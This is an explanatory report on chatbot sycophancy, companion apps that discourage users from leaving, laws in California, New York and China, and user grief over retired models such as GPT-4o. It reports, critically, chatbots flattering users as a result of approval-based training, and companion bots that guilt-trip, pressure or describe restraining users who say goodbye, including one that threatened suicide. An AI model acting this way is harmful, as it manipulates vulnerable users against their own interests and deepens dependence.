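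The study didn't test whether people would return by choice, because the researchers set the schedule and paid people to keep to it. Dependence also wasn't one of its main outcomes. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

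### The update OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. (The removal of GPT-4o itself came later.)

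OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reply that takes Carol's side scores 0.4 on the main signal and 0.9 on thumbs ratings, while a reply that asks about her sister scores 0.7 and 0.5.

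- If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the approving reply gets 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 and the questioning one gets 0.66.
- If the two signals have equal weight, the approving reply gets 0.65 and the questioning one gets 0.60.

Training now favours the approving reply, though nobody at the company has decided that flattery is good.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because users' reactions were positive. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would add sycophancy tests and block releases over behaviour problems.

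The GPT‑4o update is the best real-world evidence that training on users' approval can make a model more approving, but it wasn't a controlled test, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update can't explain the high endorsement rates that Cheng and colleagues found, because they tested an earlier version of GPT‑4o, from November 2024.

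OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, which also shows that the cycle can be interrupted. But this update was conspicuously flattering. If the chatbot had become slightly more approving with each release, users and staff would not have had such an obvious change to object to.

### Whether approval keeps rising

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did not find that newer models are more sycophantic than older ones or that users prefer sycophantic models, as would be expected if the cycle were unchecked. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest or how much money to give to someone else. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and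 were somewhat less willing to use it again (p < 0.10).

Different comparisons may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that people prefer approval. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, fairly approving chatbot with an even more approving one. Users may like approval up to about the level they already get. In that case, the cycle would stop pushing approval higher, but companies would have no commercial reason to reduce it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in approval over time.

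Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But compared with no chat, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. Apparently people discounted the flattery and still learned something from the arguments, which suggests that one-sided advice is not always worse than none. This result may not carry over to Carol, because she can check a chatbot's case for an investment against what she knows about money, but she may not know what her sister's morning was like.

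Scores for recent models depend heavily on the test. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0% and 6.7% on older sycophancy tests. Yet on ten of the Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the author, Haiku 4.5 accepted the author's framing five times. Ten posts are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can pass the older tests and still side with the user. The study with 1,000 paired conflicts found that scores also differ between the chat website and the interface for programmers, which researchers often use for testing.

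Data from real conversations avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automated grader, also a Claude model, found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users also pushed back most often on that subject, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. So Carol might still get Claude's approval by arguing, even if it did ask about her sister's morning.

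Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations. A copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's written principles, so this part of the training didn't reward replies just for pleasing users. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training, because other things changed between the two models.

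A chatbot can also approve too little. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that counts only approving replies would miss that problem and might rate a scolding chatbot as better.

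## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

A chatbot that takes Carol's side gives her a reason to come back. Some companion apps also pressure users who are about to leave. If Carol tells one at eleven at night that she is going to bed, the chatbot might reply, "You're leaving already?", or it might just wish her good night.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often popular apps try to keep people talking in this way, and how much longer people stay as a result. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since closing the window would do. In old conversations they searched for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg". They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app. Among the longest conversations the figure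 passed 50%. (A long conversation also offers more chances for a matching word to turn up.)

### How apps answer a goodbye

The researchers then audited six of the most-downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the chatbot's reply to the farewell. They collected 200 replies per app, starting a new account or conversation each time so that no app could draw on an earlier chat. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by tactic.

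Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 374 (37.4%) used at least one tactic:

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of the 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is going too soon | 12.8% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 7.9% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer or explanation | 7.4% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will want to hear | 5.8% |
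| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, for example by the wrist | 5.0% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 1.2% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 37.4%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. PolyBuzz used a tactic in 59% of its replies and Talkie in 57%, compared with 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none in its 200 replies. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no extras at the time, so its business model may explain the difference, but one app isn't enough to tell.

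The paper's abstract describes these messages as "real farewells", although no person sent them. The paper also doesn't compare the chatbots' replies with how people respond to goodbyes. A friend on the phone may well say "You're leaving already?", and few people would call that manipulation. But even without the premature-exit replies, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies used some other tactic, such as describing grabbing the user by the wrist, which friends don't usually do.

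The audit also does not show that anyone planned these replies. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so a possessive reply may simply reflect the character's personality. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions, training, or neither.

### How much longer people stay

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The app then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read a two-line goodbye exchange, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

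| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", is for messages, and it is so high mainly because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost none. The most effective tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer.

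That tactic was the line "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The comparison with "Goodbye and take care" isn't quite fair, because only the first line invites an answer. The experiment didn't test an innocent question, such as one about the user's plans for tomorrow, which might have kept people chatting just as long. People also hadn't decided to leave, because the app told them when to say goodbye. Those with their own reason to leave would probably be harder to keep.

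To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and estimated how much of each tactic's effect each feeling explained. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing". Anger was associated with more messages and more words but not with more time, so angry people may have stayed just long enough to tell the chatbot off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra engagement. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the tactics worked, because the researchers randomised the replies and not the feelings.

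In transcripts from 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% said again that they were leaving, and 42.8% were polite about it. A good deal of the extra time was therefore spent repeating goodbyes. After the chatbot, Jessie, described seizing one person by the arm, that person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the "one more thing" tactic works better after a longer chat. It kept people chatting equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a bond with the chatbot.

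### Tactics that put people off

Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. One participant in the Jessie experiment complained on Reddit that the chatbot was "suddenly possessive and clingy". The "one more thing" tactic kept people the longest, but it didn't make them any more likely to say they would quit, even though they recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. If real customers behave the same way, companies will have a commercial reason to avoid restraint and emotional neglect, but not the most effective tactic.

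Whether they do is uncertain, because these people were reacting to two lines from an app they had never used, and real users have more to lose by leaving. Even the plain goodbye scored 46 out of 100 on intention to quit. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman tried to break up with a Character.AI character that had become controlling, and it threatened to kill itself. She ended the relationship anyway, and says she is now scared to try another. Another woman went to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her think, "Maybe I shouldn't delete the app." The sample is far too small to show which reaction is more common.

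All of this concerns the end of a session. A user whom an app keeps for an extra 82 seconds every night would spend 41 more minutes a month on it, but might still delete it and not miss it. Someone else might get a plain goodbye every time and reopen the app eight times in a morning. The second person is much more likely to be dependent, and an experiment that stops ten minutes after one goodbye can't identify them. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but lose many of their users over time.

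### When the chatbot seems to need the user

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas suggests how such messages could have a more lasting effect. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort, from the caregiving system, which leads them to comfort someone who seems distressed. Unlike a favourite singer, who can console a fan but never asks for anything in return, a companion chatbot can appeal to both systems, consoling Carol at nine o'clock and sounding hurt at eleven when she wants to go to bed. Leaving then means losing a source of comfort and also feels like abandoning someone. De Freitas adds that care for a chatbot may displace care for people. Carol might spend the evening reassuring the app instead of making up with her sister.

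Replika users described this sense of duty years ago. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health, written between 2017 and 2021 on a Reddit forum for Replika users. According to the posts, Replika often told users that it was lonely or had missed them. One user felt guilty about not chatting enough and pictured the chatbot waiting by her phone. Another told Replika about a plan to delete it, and it "began to cry". That user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. A third believed their low moods had made their Replika depressed, and felt unable to delete it because it was their best friend.

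Laestadius and colleagues argue that dependence on a companion differs from other dependence on technology because users can worry that the companion will be lonely without them. People who find it hard to give up a social media site don't have this worry. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "depressed" and "suicide", so their sample was probably unusually distressed, and most users posted only once. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they tried Replika.

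Chen and Hiniker found similar exchanges in newer products, including a general-purpose assistant. When a man in a romantic relationship with ChatGPT complained that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He had come for sympathy but ended up asking the chatbot what was worrying it.

The farewell experiment gives this account little support. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" is as plain an appeal to caregiving as one could write, and it held people for less time than any other tactic. Guilt, as noted, explained nothing. De Freitas and colleagues had expected as much, on the grounds that people don't feel guilty towards someone they met 15 minutes ago. That is plausible, but it means the experiment can't tell us whether the account is right about long-term users. De Freitas makes two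 predictions that could, and has tested neither:

1. If researchers make people more attached to a chatbot, for example through repeated chats or exchanged confidences, its appeals for care should keep them longer.
2. Feeling responsible for the chatbot, or guilty about leaving it, should help explain why companion use replaces contact with people, even after allowing for how much comfort users seek from it.

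The first would be fairly easy to test. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial included people with different degrees of attachment and ended with a goodbye, so a repeat would only need to randomise the chatbot's last reply. The second is harder to test, because a person with few friends might both feel responsible for a chatbot and see little of other people. Researchers would have to randomise whether a chatbot expresses needs and follow its users' social lives for months.

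### The commercial setting

Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so companies usually gain when people stay. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that her AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and that she used up her free messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more.

Other techniques work between sessions. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that every app had default settings that took time, money or privacy from users, such as having notifications switched on. Notifications may matter more for dependence than farewells, because they start a new session when the user was doing something else. When another of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting her real boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

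The best-known lawsuit over a companion app is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had knowingly designed its chatbots to seem human and to hook children, and that her son had become dependent on one of them. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The case ended without a verdict on whether the app's design had made her son dependent or contributed to his death.

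The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It named Smirks and Pangs, an investment vehicle, as the winning bidder for the app, at just over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The app will keep running if the sale goes through. The court hearing on the sale is set for 7–8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

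The sale includes 21 million user accounts, or about $1.50 per account, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Many accounts may be dormant, and the company still faces lawsuits and state investigations, which would lower any bid. The bankruptcy isn't evidence that discouraging users from leaving when they say goodbye ruins a business, since Character.AI did this less than half as often as PolyBuzz or Talkie in the audit.

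### Rules in California, New York and China

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Whom they cover | What they do about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | All users of companion chatbots, with extra duties towards known minors | Minors get a break reminder every three hours within a session |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Minors who use chatbots | Time limits |
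| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | All users of AI companions | A reminder every three hours within a session that the chatbot isn't human |
| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Users of services that offer sustained emotional interaction | The draft had a pop-up after two hours, and reminders for users who seemed over-reliant |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has other uses, so the law may well apply to it. The law requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

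The law doesn't address farewells, though an earlier version came close. According to a mid-2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, that version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", which would arguably have covered messages such as "Please don't leave". Legislators dropped the clause before the bill passed, so a chatbot could beg a 15-year-old to stay, and the duty to suggest a break would still not apply until three hours had passed.

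Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that SB 1119 will limit minors' time with chatbots and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill.

New York's law protects adults as well as children, but its required reminder only tells users that they are talking to an AI, without suggesting a break. The law also requires a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general enforces the law, whereas California lets users sue.

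China's regulators adopted their measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers are liable if they don't comply, Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The final rules leave out customer-service and productivity bots, as Tech Jack Solutions explains in *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, so they may not cover someone like Carol, who confides in a general-purpose assistant. Providers must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

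The Chinese draft of December 2025 covered more than the length of a single session. According to GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025), it would require providers to remind users that they are talking to AI whenever they show signs of excessive reliance or addiction. A provider could hardly detect such signs without looking at use over days or weeks, which is closer to what Shi and colleagues want from regulation. But the provider would also have to distinguish dependent users from heavy users, and classifiers make many mistakes when the condition they are meant to detect is rare.

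### Whether a reminder would help

None of the farewell experiments tested a break reminder, but they and the interviews give some reasons to doubt that one would work. A three-hour threshold can miss even heavy use, because someone who opens an app nine times a day for twenty minutes each time spends three hours on it without having a three-hour session.

Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human tells most of them something they already know. Laestadius and colleagues found Replika users who said that their companion wasn't real and also that they and the companion loved each other. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said of his companion, "She actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself", and was deeply moved by it anyway.

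Suggesting a break is more useful to someone who has lost track of time than to someone who already wants to leave, and most of the people who kept writing to Jessie had said they wanted to go. A reminder might get Carol to type "good night" to her companion app, but the chatbot could then reply that it had one more thing to say.

A warning about the tactic might work better than a clock. De Freitas (2026), in a later talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they see a manipulative intent behind the message. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulation by chatbots, cites research in which people recognised manipulative designs but said the designs still influenced them.

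From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report to the state each year, but only on crisis referrals and their suicide protocols, so the reports won't show whether users take a break when reminded. An operator could find out by showing the reminder to a random half of the users who reach three hours, then comparing the two halves' total use over the next month. The length of that session would be a poor measure, because a user who stops when reminded and comes back ten minutes later would count as a success.

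## What happens when a chatbot is changed or withdrawn

When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot that people are still using, it unintentionally tests what the chatbot meant to them. A user who merely found ChatGPT useful should be disappointed to lose it, as they would be if their accounting software dropped a feature they liked, but a user who grieves had a bond with it. This tests attachment better than dependence, since someone can depend on a chatbot without feeling anything for it.

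### Replika drops erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italian users' personal data, partly because of risks to minors (Pollina and Coulter, 2023, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*). Users signed up with only a name, an email address and a gender, according to IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, so the app had no real check on age.

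At about the same time, users noticed that their Replika companions changed the subject whenever a conversation turned sexual. Luka, which makes Replika, hadn't announced anything. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes users mourning companions they called "lobotomized". Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company couldn't yet see how to make a chatbot both unfiltered and "really safe for everyone". According to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, users replied that the company's advertisements had promised them erotic chat.

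The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some of them understandably experienced it as a romantic rejection. The companion still had the same name and face and still chatted about their day, but it no longer responded to them romantically.

### OpenAI retires GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days before OpenAI replaced it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, its retirement announcement (OpenAI (2026)) and its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

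| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Began making GPT-5 the default for everyone |
| 12 August 2025 | Put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users |
| 15 August 2025 | Made GPT-5's default personality warmer, after complaints that it was too reserved |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended the last access, in custom chatbots on business and education plans |

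OpenAI first removed GPT-4o without a transition period. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's notice that old conversations with the model would open in GPT-5. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. He later promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice when it removed the model again.

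OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered more than 700 million in September 2025, it comes to about 700,000 people. Only paying users could choose the model, so the percentage understates its popularity among people who had the option. In August, free users who wanted GPT-4o back had to start paying. The number who did would be a good measure of how much people wanted the model, and better than any count of angry posts.

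### Disappointment or mourning

*Mourning the loss of AI companions* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) compared the two changes by classifying 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

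An increase in complaints is not enough to show that users were grieving, because GPT-5 also had ordinary technical problems at launch. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman admitted that the system for choosing between models had broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The researchers therefore also looked at what users' posts expressed. Sadness and anger about a loss increased on both forums, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

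These percentages are shares of posts, not of people. During an uproar, people who rarely post join in and angry users post repeatedly, so the mood of a forum can change more than the mood of its members. The smaller rise for ChatGPT is also an average over people who use it for spreadsheets and people who use it as a companion, so it doesn't show that the companion users took the loss any better than Replika's users did.

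A survey in the same paper separates disappointment from mourning more directly. Active Replika users rated how disappointed they would be to lose their companion and how much they would mourn it. They gave the same ratings for other things they were fond of, such as a favourite app, a car, a voice assistant, a game character or a pet. According to De Freitas's summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing the companion than at losing the other things, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and only a beloved pet ranked higher.

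This is good evidence that people feel something different about a companion. If respondents had been exaggerating their fondness for Replika, they would probably have exaggerated their disappointment too. But they were predicting how they would feel about an imagined loss, which people often do badly. They were also still using the app, so the survey missed anyone who had lost interest and left.

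The paper, which also includes controlled experiments, concludes that an update causes separation distress when it disrupts what users see as the AI's identity. That would explain why people mourned a Replika that could still do nearly everything it had done in January.

### Four markers of attachment

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and the people who look after them, and psychologists later extended it to adults. It has four markers:

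| Marker | What it would look like in Carol |
|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance (seeking closeness) | She keeps ChatGPT open all day because she likes having it there |
| Separation distress | She longs for the old version after an update |
| Safe haven | She opens it when something upsets her, and it calms her |
| Secure base | She dares to ring her sister, because she can come back to the chatbot if the call goes badly |

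De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four. The evidence for them is uneven.

As evidence of proximity maintenance, De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users, who chatted every day for anywhere from minutes to hours. Some kept the app open while they worked, but this habit alone is weak evidence of attachment because many people do the same with a radio. Another study offers stronger evidence: Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users who answered similar questions ranked the assistant below every human relationship, so a typical ChatGPT user doesn't seem attached by this marker.

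Separation distress has the strongest support, because the Reddit posts and the survey both point to it.

The evidence that chatbots serve as a safe haven, something people turn to when they are upset, comes mostly from experiments in which chatting with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as chatting with a stranger. Because the researchers decide who talks to the chatbot, these experiments don't show whom people seek out on their own. Surveys of people who already take their troubles to AI are better evidence of that.

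The evidence for a secure base is the weakest, as De Freitas acknowledges. In a six-week study, students who used a wellbeing companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. That is encouraging, but having a secure base means attempting something difficult because there is comfort to return to, and feeling connected doesn't show that. Studies of this kind also rarely check whether another source of support would have helped as much. This is unfortunate, because a secure base is the most important marker of whether a bond is good for someone, and a person who has one should manage more of life without the chatbot.

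*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) sets a standard for attachment that applies just as well to chatbots as to robots. It draws on the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who used the term "affectional bond" for a lasting, emotionally significant tie to one particular figure, with distress at separation. The bond is an attachment only if the figure also serves as a safe haven and a secure base, and Khan and Blagrove want to see both in people's behaviour, not just in questionnaires. Grief over a chatbot is therefore evidence of an affectional bond, but it does not establish whether the person is attached to it. Most chatbot research uses the word "attachment" more loosely.

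They also require evidence that someone prefers this particular partner to an available alternative. The removal of GPT-4o was an unusually good test of this, because GPT-5 was available in the same window and some people didn't want it.

### Lost work and lost choice

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed a relationship with the model. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This user did not see GPT-5 as a substitute, even with the same name and chat history.

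About 13% of the posts were about work, 6.3% were about both, and more than half fitted none of Lai's categories. Users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building routines around them. One described losing their creative partner without warning as "a huge blow to business". This fits the definition of dependence, since the loss was distressing and the routine was hard to replace. It also complicates the simple test, because someone whose livelihood is at stake may be as upset as someone who has lost a friend.

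Other people objected mainly to having no say. Lai used word lists to find posts that mentioned a loss of choice and posts that made claims about users' rights:

- Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also made a claim about rights, compared with 14.9% of the others.
- Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the figure was 51.6%, or 16 posts.
- Posts with explicit but milder language about lost choice were no more likely to mention rights than posts with little or none.
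- Grief and betrayal were about equally common whether or not a post mentioned choice.

Lai concludes that taking away people's choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The data fit that explanation, but they would look the same if people who complain about losing a choice also tend to say they had a right to it. The result for grief is more informative, and suggests that keeping the old model as an option would have addressed the complaint about control, which was largely separate from the sense of loss.

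For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Here too, people had several reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o: what they had built up with it over time, doubts about its replacement, and objections to how OpenAI made its decisions.

Wu's history of the model also shows that the access to GPT-4o restored in August wasn't quite what users had before. By late September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. People who wanted GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it just when they wanted comfort. Some of them had been complaining about these switches for months when the model was finally retired in February 2026, so the second protest wasn't a fresh reaction to a sudden loss.

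### Whether the newer models were colder

Many protesters said that the newer models lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim in March 2026. They wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a romantic approach to the chatbot. They ran each conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI model score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

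| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or overreaching advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy between the models were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115), but the differences in noticing crises and in giving advice were not. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for noticing the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that should come from a professional, especially about panic attacks. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in caution for a loss of empathy.

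The test has trouble supporting that conclusion, for several reasons:

- It didn't include the models that people were complaining about. Paying users moved from GPT-4o to the full GPT-5 in August, and most were using GPT-5.2 by the final retirement. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model.
- It may not have included the GPT-4o that people missed. The researchers used OpenAI's interface for programmers. According to Wu, the newest fixed version of GPT-4o there dates from November 2024, and OpenAI had withdrawn access to the later ChatGPT version by mid-February 2026.
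- All three models had an instruction to be warm, which could hide differences in how warm they are without one.
- Scores close to 9 leave little room for one model to beat another.

OpenAI partly agreed with the users, since it made GPT-5 warmer within eight days. Tests with scripted strangers may also not be able to measure some of what users missed. A perfectly empathetic reply can still sound different from the ones Carol has been getting since January. If GPT-5 was just as comforting, the grief makes more sense as a reaction to losing a particular companion. Some of the warmth people missed may also have been the sycophancy OpenAI was trying to reduce.

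### Grief and harm

The people who post about a lost chatbot are not typical users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged almost four posts each, and anyone who used the hashtag already wanted to keep the model. People campaigning in public also have a reason to express strong feelings. De Freitas told Boles that the people in the Reddit study may have had fewer friends offline, and expects the average person to react less strongly.

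*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined posts from the first 48 hours after the August change and found language of attachment in 78.4% of the Japanese posts but 38.2% of the English ones. Culture and differences in who was posting in each language may each explain part of that gap. With this much variation, a figure from one hashtag or forum can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users.

Grief doesn't show that the bond was harmful either, because people grieve the loss of both good and bad relationships. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes two women who lost companions on Doubao, a Chinese chatbot that dropped its companion feature on 15 July 2026, when the new national rules took effect. Li, a 24-year-old student, had talked to hers for more than five hours a day at one stage, and credits it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt.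 Chen had modelled hers on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it, and says it made her cling harder to the past. Both were distraught when they lost their companions, so we can't judge from their distress which of them was better off for having had one.

To find out, researchers would have to follow people for longer. The Reddit study stops 30 days after each change, when people who will later recover may still be miserable. Participants became less lonely when Zhao and colleagues asked them to give up AI for two weeks, but they knew they would get it back, so the result may not apply to Li or Chen. It does show that losing a chatbot can have benefits, which people protesting the loss are unlikely to mention.

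These episodes do establish one harm, which is that attachment to a chatbot leaves people exposed to whatever the company does next. De Freitas makes this point, though he doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself. Any close relationship carries the risk of loss, but with a chatbot, a single business decision can impose that loss on thousands of people on the same day, and their friends may not understand why they are sad.

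### Gentler endings

Human relationships often have natural endpoints, such as when a course of therapy finishes or a colleague moves away. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of such endpoints among the traits that can make an AI companion harmful, along with the risk that the company will discontinue the companion.

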